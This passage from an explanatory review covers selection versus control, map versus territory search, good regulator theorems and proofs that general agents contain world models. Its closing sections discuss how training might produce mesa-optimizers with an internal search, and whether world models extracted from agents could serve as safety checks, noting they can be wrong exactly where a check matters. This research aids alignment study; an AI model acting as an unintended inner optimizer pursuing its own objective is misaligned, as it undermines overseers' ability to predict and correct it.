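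MacDermott and colleagues could accept much of this, since they already describe their score as evidence relative to a set of variables. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies similarly that the measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate objectives. Such a score can still be useful, as long as nobody treats the best-fitting objective as the system's actual objective.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite this critique and agree that behavior alone isn't enough, partly because an agent that has a goal may still fail for lack of ability. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids one move at a time. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

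They then placed a key in some of the grids. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model succeeded every time. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it toward the key. The hypothesis that the model is trying to reach the goal square predicts most of this behavior but not the detours. The model might also have a weak goal of collecting keys, or it might have misjudged whether the key was needed. Arghal and colleagues therefore examined the model's internal activity for information about the grid and the model's planned moves.

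## Steering without an internal search

Yudkowsky's measure counts possibilities, but optimizers differ in how many they can try. A SAT solver working on the two-room formula can test any of the assignments, while the robot carries out only one sequence of actions. Demski's *Selection vs Control* divides optimizers by this difference.

A selection process tries candidates, finds out how good each one is and outputs one of them. It can try any candidate at any time, and trying one doesn't change how good the others are. Only the final output matters. Training a neural network is a typical example.

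A control process takes a single path. Demski's main example is a heat-seeking missile, which turns toward its target as its sensor readings come in. Each turn affects both the result and what the missile can still do afterward, and the full result comes too late to guide the steering. *Control vs Selection*, a later post that builds on Demski's, describes a hypothetical device that can teleport its user to any point in space and back. Someone could use it to find the missile's target by selection.

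Optimization power is easier to measure for selection than for control, because the candidates and the criterion are explicit, so one can compare the output with a random candidate. For a controller, someone has to decide what else it could have done, and often what its goal is. Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers selection but not control. Demski thought this wasn't obviously right, because it excludes things much more powerful than bottle caps.

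### From thermostat to chess program

Demski goes through a series of systems to ask when a controller becomes an agent:

| System | Sensors | World model | Search while it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | One, for temperature | No explicit one | None |
| Plant | Many, for light, water and so on | No explicit one | None |
| Guided missile | A heat sensor, for example | Possibly a simple one | Probably none |
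| Chess program | Reads the position on the board | The rules of chess | Yes, through possible moves |

An ordinary thermostat stores its target temperature. Demski points out that a similar device could have many sensors and many corrective mechanisms, with no single part that represents the target. Plants also achieve complex results in complex environments without storing the goal anywhere inside them.

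A missile can have a world model without a search. Suppose it is 2,000 meters from an aircraft and closing at 500 meters per second, while the aircraft crosses to the right at 100 meters per second. The missile will arrive in about four seconds, so its computer aims 400 meters to the right of the aircraft's current position. It repeats the calculation with each new reading. The calculation uses a prediction and an explicit target, but the computer never compares different courses. Demski wasn't sure that real missiles work this way. If they do, they aren't optimizers by Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

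A chess program is a controller because it plays each game once and every move counts. But it chooses its moves by selection, trying out many continuations on an internal board it can reset. Demski calls this the best known way to build very powerful controllers. Such a program seems clearly agent-like, though Demski thinks systems become agent-like earlier in the series.

When a controller contains a search, either one can succeed while the other fails. The search succeeds if it finds the best option according to the world model, while the controller succeeds only if the outcome in the world is good. For example, the two-room planner fails when the real door is locked, even though its search succeeds.

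A search can also contain something like a controller. When a clause-learning solver picks its next variable, it uses time it can't recover, so each choice matters. If testing a candidate takes a lot of time or other resources, it may be worth modeling the space of candidates and planning which tests would reveal the most.

### How far a controller can get without searching

One reader thought Demski had the relationship between search and control backward, and that people search when they can't do control theory. To heat a hot tub from 60°F to 102°F, one could test many schedules for turning the heater on and off, but none would beat leaving it on until the water is warm enough. Demski answered that search needs knowledge too, and is most useful in games like chess, where the rules are fully known and nothing is hidden.

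The paper on learned optimization concentrated on selection. A co-author explained that a selector given a very different input still picks an output that scores well on its objective, whereas a controller seems more likely to stop working. The co-author had little confidence in this argument, and added that behavior ultimately causes the damage.

Demski agreed that the argument was weak. A trained model might resemble the missile, with an explicit world model and goal but no search. If someone found a way to prevent mesa-optimizers by limiting the computing power available for internal search, that method might not prevent a model like this, which wouldn't need much computing power.

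The co-author expected harder tasks to require search. A missile that also has to pick a good target and evade countermeasures would be difficult to control with formulas alone. But AlphaStar and OpenAI Five played the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 well without any built-in search.

Chess now provides better evidence of steering without an internal search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes networks trained on 10 million games to predict the value of each legal move, as evaluated by the chess engine Stockfish. The largest networks reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans. They compare the legal moves but don't play out what might follow. The network in *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) gives its move in a single pass, without scoring the moves one by one.

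They also warn against reading too much into the ratings. The agent had a rating of 2895 against humans but only 2299 in a tournament against chess engines. Nobody has tested these networks at the slower pace of classical chess, either. They therefore describe the networks as playing at "master" level, not "grandmaster" level.

So a controller can play strong chess without the explicit search that Demski described in 2019. But search played a large part in producing it. Stockfish searches, and the network that Miłosz and colleagues started from had learned to imitate the results of a tree search. As with the table-based learner, most of the searching happened before the system had to act. The networks might also do something like a search within a single pass, but we can't tell from their moves alone.

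Solving chess positions and playing chess games are partly separate skills. When Miłosz and colleagues trained the network further on puzzles alone, its puzzle accuracy rose more than with any other method they tried, but its playing strength fell by about 260 rating points. A player rated 260 points below its opponent can expect to score about 18% of the available points. A puzzle is a fixed position with a right answer, whereas each move in a game helps determine which positions come next, as in Demski's description of control.

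### When every choice counts

Demski looked for a single feature that separates selection from control. Accurate feedback doesn't separate them, because gradient descent is selection but often gets noisy feedback, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. Another possible difference is that in selection, earlier choices don't affect later options.

In the multi-armed bandit problem, someone repeatedly picks one of several options with random payoffs, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. No pick changes the odds for later ones, but Demski still counts this as control because each pick brings a real gain or loss as well as information.

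Whether a process is control depends on how its results are scored. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, compare a trial of treatments for a severe disease with a test of cosmetic creams. In the medical trial, every patient's result matters, whereas the cosmetics company cares only about the quality of the cream it finally sells.

Suppose three treatments work for 60%, 50% and 30% of people, and a different 100 people try each one. The cumulative regret is 40, because on average 40 fewer people benefit than if all 300 had received the best treatment. The simple regret depends only on which treatment is recommended at the end, and is 0 for the best treatment and 0.1 for the second best.

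Bubeck and colleagues prove that a method can't be ideal for both. Suppose that, for any set of options, a method's expected cumulative regret after n picks is at most a constant times ε(n). Then for any three or more options that either succeed or fail, with different success rates below 100%, there is some order of the options for which

expected simple regret ≥ (Δ/2) × e<sup>−D × ε(n)</sup>

Δ is the gap between the best two success rates, and D is a constant that doesn't depend on n. A smaller ε(n) makes the right-hand side larger. The best methods for minimizing cumulative regret keep its growth logarithmic in n, so their simple regret can't shrink faster than some power of n. Trying all the options equally often makes simple regret shrink exponentially.

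This is because a method that keeps cumulative regret low rarely tries options that look bad. If the best treatment happens to fail for its first few patients, the method is slow to find out that this was bad luck. With a small or moderate number of picks, though, it can still make better recommendations than equal testing does.

The question came from programs that play Go. Simulating a bad move does no more harm than simulating a good one, because only the move the program plays affects the game. Choosing each move is therefore a selection problem, even though the game as a whole is a control problem.

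This fits the definition Demski thought best, in which selection is like an offline algorithm and control is like an online one. An offline algorithm can do badly for millions of steps as long as it eventually produces something good, whereas each output of an online algorithm matters as it comes. A company wouldn't put an untrained network on its website to learn from customers, because the network has to be acceptable from the start. Demski still felt something was missing, partly because evolution seemed to be selection but looked more like an online algorithm.

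### Searching the map or the territory

Wentworth's *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021) instead distinguishes searches by what they operate on. Google Maps compares routes in a stored description of the roads, so it searches a map. A thermostat operates directly on the world, which Wentworth calls searching the territory, although a thermostat doesn't compare candidates.

Wentworth's main example does involve comparing candidates. The task is to find the rock in a pile that comes closest to a reference weight without being heavier. With a balance scale, one can do it like this:

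1. Compare the next rock with the reference weight, and throw it away if it is heavier.
2. Otherwise, compare it with the best rock so far, and keep whichever is heavier.
3. Repeat until there are no rocks left.

Suppose the reference weighs 500 grams and the rocks weigh 430, 520, 480, 610 and 495 grams. The best rock so far is first the 430-gram one, then the 480-gram one and finally the 495-gram one. The balance shows only which side is heavier, so nobody learns what any rock weighs.

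To search a map instead, one weighs the reference and all the rocks, enters the weights in a spreadsheet, and follows the same three steps on the numbers. Someone then has to find the 495-gram rock in the pile.

Making the spreadsheet is extra work for a single task, but it can save work when there are more. If someone next wants the heaviest rock under 450 grams, the spreadsheet already contains the answer, while using the balance would take five more comparisons. The spreadsheet also shows that the 430-gram and 520-gram rocks together weigh 950 grams, and one can prepare it before knowing what the task will be. Similarly, making a street map to find one route would be wasteful, but thousands of people can use the same map for different routes.

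A map also adds sources of error. If the scale has drifted and reads 10 grams too high when weighing the last rock, that 495-gram rock goes into the spreadsheet as 505 grams. The search then rejects it and picks the 480-gram rock. Someone could also round the weights too much, corrupt the spreadsheet or bring back the wrong rock. The other method only requires the balance to work. One reader added that whoever makes a map has to guess what information the search will need, since a list of weights doesn't help to find the most beautiful rock.

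Engineers sometimes deliberately run an optimization algorithm on a physical system instead of on a model of it. *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (2021) describes how to run such algorithms in a feedback loop with the system, and *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) discusses this approach for electricity grids. Normally, the algorithm would need equations to predict how each setting would affect the grid. Here, the controller applies a setting, measures the result and uses the measurements to calculate the next setting. It can react to disturbances without having to predict them. But it tries every setting on the real grid, so each one has real consequences.

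*PCT and Beyond* (2016) treats feedback control as a search over actions tried in the world, and says that this search runs into trouble if the agent can't observe what its actions do or can get stuck at a local optimum. The agent then has to plan, which means estimating the effects of its actions, searching over hypothetical ones and carrying out the best.

### Where evolution belongs

Demski considers evolution an obvious case of selection. One reader disagreed after checking it against the features of a selection process. Organisms do get direct feedback, but evolution can only modify organisms that already exist. How well an organism does also depends on what evolved before it, because other organisms are a large part of its environment. Evolution also has no final output, since each generation matters as it comes. Demski doesn't regard small modifications as a problem, because many search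 algorithms move in small steps. But the other points make evolution look more like control.

Wentworth's test groups evolution with the thermostat, because evolution tries out real organisms in the real world without using a model. Describing evolution as a search over all DNA sequences is questionable, because it samples only a tiny part of that space and, Wentworth argues, an objectively defined search space exists only in a model.

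The two classifications are compatible because Demski's is based on whether many candidates are tried, and Wentworth's is based on where the trials take place. Evolution is unusual in that it tries many candidates in the territory.

### One system, two descriptions

Another reader doubted that Wentworth's distinction was real, because a map is also physical. The reader argued that the spreadsheet is as much a part of the world as the rocks, and that the only difference is where the information is stored.

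That is true, but it matters in practice where the information is stored. If someone swaps two entries in the spreadsheet, the search picks the wrong rock even though the rocks haven't changed. The balance method keeps no separate record of the weights, so nothing in it can go out of date.

The difference between searching a map and searching the territory seems to be one of degree. Suppose someone uses a balance to sort 1,000 rocks by weight. This takes roughly 10,000 comparisons, but finding a match for each new reference weight then takes only about ten, instead of a thousand or more. The row of rocks stores information for later use, as a map does, yet it consists of the rocks themselves. Wentworth accepts that one can sometimes arrange the territory like this, though a map is usually much easier to rearrange. Other cases mix the two, such as a missile that flies to the right area by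 GPS and then finds its target with sensors.

Demski raised a similar doubt about selection and control, suggesting that they may be two ways of analyzing a system rather than two kinds of system. For example, one can study how a chess program selects moves internally, or test how well it plays against a human. A co-author of the paper on learned optimization agreed.

The term "internal search" describes a chess program better than a thermostat, because the program compares the results of different moves whether or not anyone analyzes it. An engineer can analyze a thermostat as if it compared the results of heating and not heating, but only the engineer makes that comparison.

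### Choosing one career

Richard Ngo applied the distinction to goals in *On Goal-Models* (February 2026). He prefers to think of a goal as a model of how one wants the world to be. Economists and decision theorists often describe it instead as a utility function, which scores every possible state of the world. A rocket fixed on a target keeps checking whether it is on course and corrects its path, without calculating how bad it would be to miss in each direction.

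Ngo thinks this describes people best when they are already close to their goals, like a chief executive who is trying to keep a company growing steadily. A high school student who wants to run a major company is too far from that goal to steer toward it, and first has to select a plan that is likely to work. Similarly, dancers control their movements during a performance but have to choose a piece beforehand.

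These examples suggest that people use selection to make large decisions and control to carry them out. Ngo offers an alternative, in which the criterion that selection needs comes from a person's identity. People who think of themselves as successful, or as good, keep adjusting their lives to maintain that identity, partly by choosing goals and plans that fit it. If so, the outermost process may be control.

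One reader objected that the student's choice is already control in Demski's sense, because the student gets only one career. A dancer who learned half a dozen dances and performed them all for a coach, who picked the best, would be closer to selection. The coach's taste might still differ from that of the judges at a competition, but that gap is much smaller than the one between a plan for a career and the career itself. This reader distinguishes control from selection by the size of the gap that a world model has to bridge.

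Ngo is right that the student compares plans. The student can imagine a dozen careers and discard eleven, as a chess program discards most of the moves it considers. But the reader is right about the career, because the student has only one working life in which to find out whether the choice was good.

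## Does steering require a world model?

The table-based learner reaches its reward even though no entry in its table records where a step leads. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a much more general claim in 1991. As *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) summarizes it, the world is its own best model, and all intelligent behavior can come from a loop of sensing and acting without explicit representations. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) had already claimed to prove what sounds like the opposite.

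Both sides have a point, partly because they mean different things by "world model". Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls the term "loosely defined" and notes that people apply it to predictive models, learned simulators and systems that generate observations and actions together. Each theorem on the question uses its own definition, and its conclusion depends largely on that definition.

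### What Conant and Ashby proved

Conant and Ashby's regulator is anything that responds to a system in order to control an outcome. One of their examples is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The system includes the bird and the gun, the regulator is in the hunter's brain, and the outcome is where the shot goes. They call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Entropy measures how unpredictable something is. Two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. (By this measure, a hunter who always misses in the same way does as well as one who always hits.)

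The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to the same state of the system in the same way. The proof is short:

1. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes picks at random between two responses to the same state, and they lead to different outcomes.
2. It could then pick the response with the more common outcome more often. That would make the outcomes more predictable, so the regulator wasn't optimal after all.
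3. All the responses it uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. The simplest regulator uses only one of them.

Conant and Ashby concluded from this that making a model is necessary, and that a brain that regulates successfully and efficiently must learn by forming models of its environment. They conceded that some optimal regulators are not models, but called those unnecessarily complex.

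Conant and Ashby's conclusion depends on defining a "model" as any rule that assigns one response to each state. Suppose the task is to keep a pan of water at boiling point, and the regulator always leaves the burner on. The regulator is optimal because the water always ends up at the same temperature. It also counts as a model of the pan under this definition, since it gives the same response to every state, but nobody could learn anything about the pan by studying the regulator. Richens and colleagues also object that the supposed model could be a constant function.

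### Storing information for an unknown task

Wentworth (2021) also objects, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, that the proof assumes the regulator can observe the system's state directly. The regulator then has nothing to reconstruct, and it could count as a model just by copying the state to its output.

Wentworth's first repair gives the regulator only partial evidence about the state and has it maximize expected utility instead of minimizing entropy. The simplest optimal regulator responds the same way to any two pieces of evidence that lead to the same probabilities for the possible states. It therefore behaves as if it calculated those probabilities and then discarded the evidence. But it doesn't have to calculate them, since a table listing the response to each piece of evidence would produce the same behavior. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) extends this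 version to cases where chance also affects the outcome.

A second repair does support a conclusion about the regulator's internals. In this version, the regulator receives evidence, stores some of it, and only later learns its task. For example, suppose someone secretly picks one of two coins, which land heads 70% and 30% of the time, and flips it ten times. A system watches the flips and makes a note. It then has to accept or refuse a bet that the coin is the one that favors heads.

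If the bet is always at even odds, the note only has to record whether there were more heads than tails. If the bet can come at any odds, the note must record the number of heads. Six heads make it 84% likely that the coin favors heads, and seven make it 97% likely. A bet that risks 10 to win 1 is worth taking only above 91%, so the system has to refuse it after six heads and accept it after seven. For any two different numbers of heads, some bet is worth taking after one but not the other. The note needn't record the order of the flips, which leaves 11 possible notes instead of 1,024. The number of heads determines the probability of each coin, and vice versa, so the smallest sufficient note is equivalent to that probability.

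Wentworth proves this in general for a regulator that makes optimal decisions, stores as little as possible and faces a rich enough variety of later tasks. This is a much better reason to speak of a model, because the regulator's memory does contain information about the system. But that information is an estimate of the system's state. It covers how the state would respond to actions only if the unknown state includes facts about how things work, such as whether a door is locked. The conditions are also strict, since a system with spare memory could store all ten flips and bet just as well.

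### A controller that cancels a disturbance

Control theory has a narrower result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. For example, suppose a room steadily loses 500 watts of heat, and a heater's controller supplies 250 watts for every degree the room is below its target. The room settles two degrees too cold, because the controller supplies 500 watts only when the error is two degrees.

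Engineers solve this by adding up the error over time and setting the heating according to the total. While the room is too cold, the total grows and so does the heating. Once the room stays at its target, the total stops changing and keeps the heating at 500 watts, so the stored total matches the constant heat loss. If the heat loss rose and fell in a regular wave instead, the controller would need a part that can produce a wave with the same period.

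In its original form, the principle applies to linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes. It covers controllers that receive the error as feedback and bring it to exactly zero in the long run for every disturbance of a given type, even when the properties of the controlled system change slightly. Such a controller must contain a model of the process that generates the disturbance. This need not be a model of the room, and a controller that tolerates small errors doesn't need a model at all.

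### Beliefs that an observer can assign

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that attempts to generalize Conant and Ashby's theorem often need strong assumptions. Artificial life research has also produced many systems that do their tasks with no apparent model. Virgo and colleagues' theorem covers every good regulator, including these systems, but it uses a different definition of having a model. Under this definition, an observer must be able to assign the system beliefs that change consistently as it acts and receives sensor readings.

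The theorem is about an agent and an environment that change in steps, without chance. At each step the agent's internal state determines its action, the environment changes and produces a sensor reading, and the reading changes the agent's state. A simple thermostat fits this description. Suppose the room gets one degree warmer per step with the heating on and one degree colder with it off. The thermostat turns on at 19 degrees or below, turns off at 21 or above, and stays as it is at 20. An observer can assign beliefs to it as follows:

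1. Choose the good set, which contains the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. Here the temperature should be from 19 to 21, with the thermostat on or off, so there are six combinations.
2. Find a regulating set, a part of the good set that the system never leaves once it is there. "On at 21" can't belong to it, because the room would reach 22, and neither can "off at 19". The other four combinations form a loop: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21, off at 20, and back to the start.
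3. For each state of the agent, collect the environment states that occur with it in the regulating set. These are the agent's beliefs. When it is on, the thermostat "believes" that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and when it is off, that the room is at 20 or 21.
4. Check that the beliefs change consistently. Someone who thinks the room is at 19 or 20 and heats it should expect 20 or 21. If the sensor reads 21, the thermostat turns off, and 21 is among its new beliefs. If the sensor reads 20, it stays on and its beliefs include 20. They also include 19, which the reading has ruled out, but the definition allows an agent to forget.

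Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent has a regulating set inside the good set if and only if an observer can assign the agent beliefs that change consistently and always imply that its goal is met. The agent doesn't have to be optimal or simple, or see the whole environment. The theorem even covers an animal that regulates only its own body temperature, and the beliefs assigned to it are still about its surroundings.

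However, the observer decides where the agent ends, what counts as good and which regulating set to use. In the thermostat example, the observer also supplies the fact that heating adds one degree per step, because the thermostat doesn't store it. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a regulator contains enough information to predict the effects of its actions.

Virgo and colleagues accept this, and give a doorstop as an example. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its only belief, roughly that the door is where it should be, never changes. According to the theorem it has a model, but a trivial one. A thermostat has two beliefs, so its model is only slightly less trivial, while a detective's beliefs change with every clue and witness. Because some models are trivial, Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's advice that anyone designing a regulator should start by building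 a model.

### What an agent's choices reveal

Richens and colleagues ask what a system must contain if it can pursue a wide range of goals, unlike a doorstop, which has one job. They define a world model more strictly, as an estimate of every transition probability in the environment, meaning the probability that a given action in a given state leads to another given state. These estimates are enough to predict the effects of any sequence of actions.

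The environments have a finite number of states and at least two actions. Every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent sees the whole state and has a goal-conditioned policy, which gives an action for each goal and each history of events.

The goals consist of sub-goals, such as being in the kitchen at the next step or eventually reaching the charger. A goal can require a sequence of sub-goals or allow a choice between sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The failure rate δ limits how far the agent may fall short of the best possible policy. If the best policy achieves a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.04 must achieve it at least 76.8% of the time.

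The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and watching its first action. Suppose a door opens on 70% of pushes and then swings shut. A robot's goal is either to raise its left arm now and then have the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or to raise its right arm now and then have the door open more than k times. The robot can't influence how many pushes work, so it can only bet on the likelier result, and the arm it raises shows which result it chose.

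| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better arm to raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

As k increases, an optimal robot switches from right to left at 7. Somebody who has never seen the door can conclude from this that it opens on about seven pushes in ten. A robot with a failure rate of 0.04 also has to switch at 7, because the worse option is never nearly as good as the better one. With a failure rate of 0.5, it might switch at 6 or 8, but not at 5 or 9.

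Each push requires two sub-goals, one for getting to the door and pushing it and one for the result. The first action adds another, so ten pushes make a goal of depth 21. In general, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.04, the bound is about 0.10 for n = 51 (25 pushes) and about 0.05 for n = 201 (100 pushes). Unreliable agents also reveal their environment if they can handle deep enough goals. With a failure rate of δ = 0.9, the bound reaches 0.05 at n = 2,001. But for a rare event with P = 0.001, an agent with δ = 0.04 and n = 201 can be off by about 0.003, three times P, so it needn't have learned that the event is possible.

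Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents. This is correct if it means that a general agent needs the information in a world model, but it doesn't follow that the agent has anything like an internal map. The argument applies equally to a gigantic table that lists the right first action for every either-or goal, with the probabilities implicit in its entries. Richens and colleagues themselves say they prove that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Brooks could therefore still be right that engineers needn't build explicit representations, but he would be wrong if he meant that a general agent can avoid learning how its environment works.

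### A test, and an exception for short-sighted agents

To test the method, Richens and colleagues generated random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible results. They trained ten agents for each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 random steps, and estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. For goals of depth up to 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Increasing the depth to 600 only reduced the error to 0.031.

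All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the method still recovered a model from their choices. This is encouraging because no real agent is good at everything. However, each agent was designed to build a model from its experience and plan with it, so the experiment only shows that one can recover a model from the choices of an agent that has one. It doesn't test whether an agent that isn't designed to build a model learns one anyway.

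The theorem has an exception for short-sighted agents, which only have to reach a target at the next step and need no such model. If pushing a door opens it more often than kicking it, the agent should push whether the chances are 2% and 1% or 99% and 98%, so its choice doesn't reveal which pair is right. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can narrow down any transition probability from the policy of an optimal short-sighted agent. Their proof uses an environment where all actions have the same effects, so every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities. When the actions do differ, though, the agent must rank them correctly, so even short-sighted success can require some information about the environment.

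### How much the theorem assumes

The original proof covers only agents that fully observe their environment and never act at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both restrictions for failure rates below one half. The limit is needed because an agent can do at least half as well as the best policy by tossing a coin for every either-or goal, and its choices then reveal nothing about the environment.

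Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. For example, one can ask a robot to bet either that a door will open on the next push or that it will stay shut for s pushes in a row. If each push has a probability P = 0.3 of opening the door, the door stays shut three times in a row with probability 0.34 and four times with probability 0.24. An optimal robot therefore bets on "shut" when s is 3 and on "opens" when s is 4. Those two choices show that P is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

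Cifuentes points out that the extension to partly hidden environments is less impressive than it sounds. It applies even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without noticing, and wandering at random is an optimal way to do it. The agent only has to get its first choice right. If the goals instead refer to what the agent observes, the agent may not need to know the underlying world. Cifuentes adds that the theorem might also fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly.

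A more basic worry is that no real agent may be good at such a wide range of goals. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that uniform competence is unattainable, proving that a policy that isn't optimal will exceed any given failure rate on some sufficiently deep goal. Their proof covers only policies that pick actions from the current state and the goal, without using the history. It doesn't contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which is about a fixed depth, but it suggests that few agents will meet that theorem's assumption for deep goals, where the theorem would be most informative. However, the proof by Richens and colleagues needs only a small family of either-or goals for each transition, so an agent doesn't have to be good at everything.

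Lu and colleagues therefore check one transition at a time. If an agent does well on goals that depend only on a particular transition, its choices give an accurate estimate of that transition, whatever it does elsewhere. In a maze with 625 positions, they put a key and a door at transitions that had passed the check, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it. The agent took nearly optimal routes to the key and the door, but when it had to write on the paper, it wandered and often got stuck in loops. However, the check requires the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it.

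Richens and colleagues hope that people could extract world models from capable agents and use them to check whether the agents' plans are safe. Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent performs badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behavior looks competent. An extracted model could therefore be wrong about the parts of the world that the agent handles worst, where a safety check would be most useful.

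### Environments that change

So far, the environment has stayed the same while the goals varied. *Robust agents learn causal world models*, a 2024 paper by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, keeps the goal fixed and varies the environment. An agent that does well under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model, which represents what causes what in that environment.

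Richens and colleagues explain in their later paper that this takes more knowledge than pursuing many goals does. Suppose a room's temperature and the reading on its thermometer always change together. An agent can plan for any goal in that room if it knows how likely each combination is after each action. It doesn't need to know whether the temperature causes the reading or the reverse. If someone holds a match to the thermometer, the high reading no longer means that the room is warm, and an agent that doesn't know the causal direction can't work this out.

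Both results assume that someone tells the agent which task or environment it faces. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have to find this out for themselves. It considers two environments that look the same at some point but require different actions there, and proves that if an agent does nearly as well as possible in both, its memory at that point must differ between them. Like Wentworth's second repair, this is a theorem about what a system has to store.

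The experiment used a small world with a corridor that leads to a fork. The agent knows whether its goal is up or down, but in half of the cases the "up" and "down" actions are swapped, and nothing in the corridor shows whether they are. An agent without memory can't succeed more than half the time. The one trained in this experiment succeeded only 19% of the time, because it often dithered at the fork or went back. An agent that also received its last few positions and actions succeeded 88% of the time, since it could try one direction, see where it ended up and turn round if it was wrong.

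A policy can remember which environment it is in without having a world model. In the fork world, its memory could be a single bit that means "swapped", with a fixed response to each value. To derive a world model, Yamin and colleagues must also assume that the memory is good enough to estimate how well each action would do on a set of test goals about the next step. One can then use the memory to work out approximately what each action would lead to. This assumption is strong because it comes close to assuming that the memory can already predict the effects of actions.

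### A solver, a planner and a thermostat

These theorems have quite different consequences for a SAT solver that prints its answer, a SAT planner that accepts any goal and carries out its plan, and the on-off thermostat:

| Result | SAT solver | SAT planner that acts | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | Doesn't apply, since it regulates nothing | Applies for a fixed goal, if it always succeeds and never varies its response | Doesn't apply, since the temperature keeps varying |
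| Wentworth's second repair | Doesn't apply, since it gets the whole problem at once | Applies in part, since it has a description before it gets a goal but may store more than it needs | Doesn't apply, since it stores nothing for a later task |
| Internal model principle | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply, since it isn't a linear feedback system | Doesn't apply, since its error never settles at zero |
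| Virgo and colleagues | At most a trivial model | Applies if the goal is to keep something true | Applies, with two beliefs |
| Richens and colleagues | Doesn't apply, since it takes no actions | Applies if its description is accurate and every state is reachable | Doesn't apply, since it accepts only one simple kind of goal |

The solver meets almost none of the assumptions of these theorems, so they don't imply that it has a world model, no matter how good it is at finding satisfying assignments.

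The thermostat isn't a model even in Conant and Ashby's weak sense. At 20 degrees it may be on or off, depending on whether the room has been warming or cooling, so its response isn't a function of the temperature. Adding a dial that changes the target makes it slightly more general, but "eventually reach 22 degrees" is a goal of depth 1, and the bound from Richens and colleagues applies only at depth 2 or more. The thermostat still steers reliably, and under the only theorem by which it has a model, the observer supplies most of that model.

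Of the three, only the planner can meet the assumptions of Richens and colleagues, and only if the two-room world is changed. The robot can't return to room A and an open door never closes, so some states can't be reached from others. Adding actions for going back and closing the door fixes this. Every transition probability is then 0 or 1, so the error bound is zero. Someone who could only give the planner goals and watch its first actions could work out exactly how the two-room world works.

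The result changes if the planner's description is wrong. Suppose the formula treats every push on a door as certain to work, while the real door opens on only 70% of pushes. Given the either-or goals about ten pushes, the planner bets on "more than k" for every k up to 9. At k = 9 its failure rate is 97%, so the theorem guarantees very little about the real door. But the same calculation, applied to the planner's choices, still yields an estimate of 1, the probability the formula assumes. Richens and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for this situation. If an agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own model, one can recover that model from them, including its mistakes.

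## Looking for search and world models inside trained networks

We can find a SAT planner's assumptions about a door by reading its formula. A trained neural network has no such formula to read. Gradient descent sets its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, and nobody chooses the algorithm that those weights carry out. The algorithm could be a collection of rules of thumb, a search, or a mixture of the two, with or without a world model. These possibilities may be hard to tell apart from the network's behavior until it faces a situation unlike its training, so researchers have begun to look inside.

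### Why training might produce a search

Hubinger and colleagues start from the idea that doing well in many different situations takes a certain amount of optimization power. Training can supply it in advance by tuning the network's responses, or the network can supply it later by searching. They describe the trade-off with a toy model:

bits per situation = (P − f(x)) / N + x

P is the optimization power that training provides, and N is the number of situations that each need a completely different response. The network's own search adds x bits in every situation, but training has to use f(x) bits of P to build that search. The rest of P is divided among stored responses for the N situations.

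Suppose P is 1,000, and a search that adds 20 bits costs 500 to build:

| Number of situations | Stored responses only | With a search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 bits each | 70 bits each |
| 25 | 40 | 40 |
| 100 | 10 | 25 |

Training has to build the search procedure only once, so search becomes more useful as the number of situations the network must handle grows. Tic-tac-toe doesn't require search, because a few simple rules are enough for perfect play.

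Hubinger and colleagues also argue that training on a single maze might produce a network that can solve all mazes. Training tends to favor simple networks, and a general method for solving mazes has a much shorter description than a list of every turn in one long maze.

They also give reasons for doubt. Gradient descent moves by small improvements, and a partly formed search algorithm may not improve performance at all. If training penalizes slow networks, it also favors responses worked out in advance.

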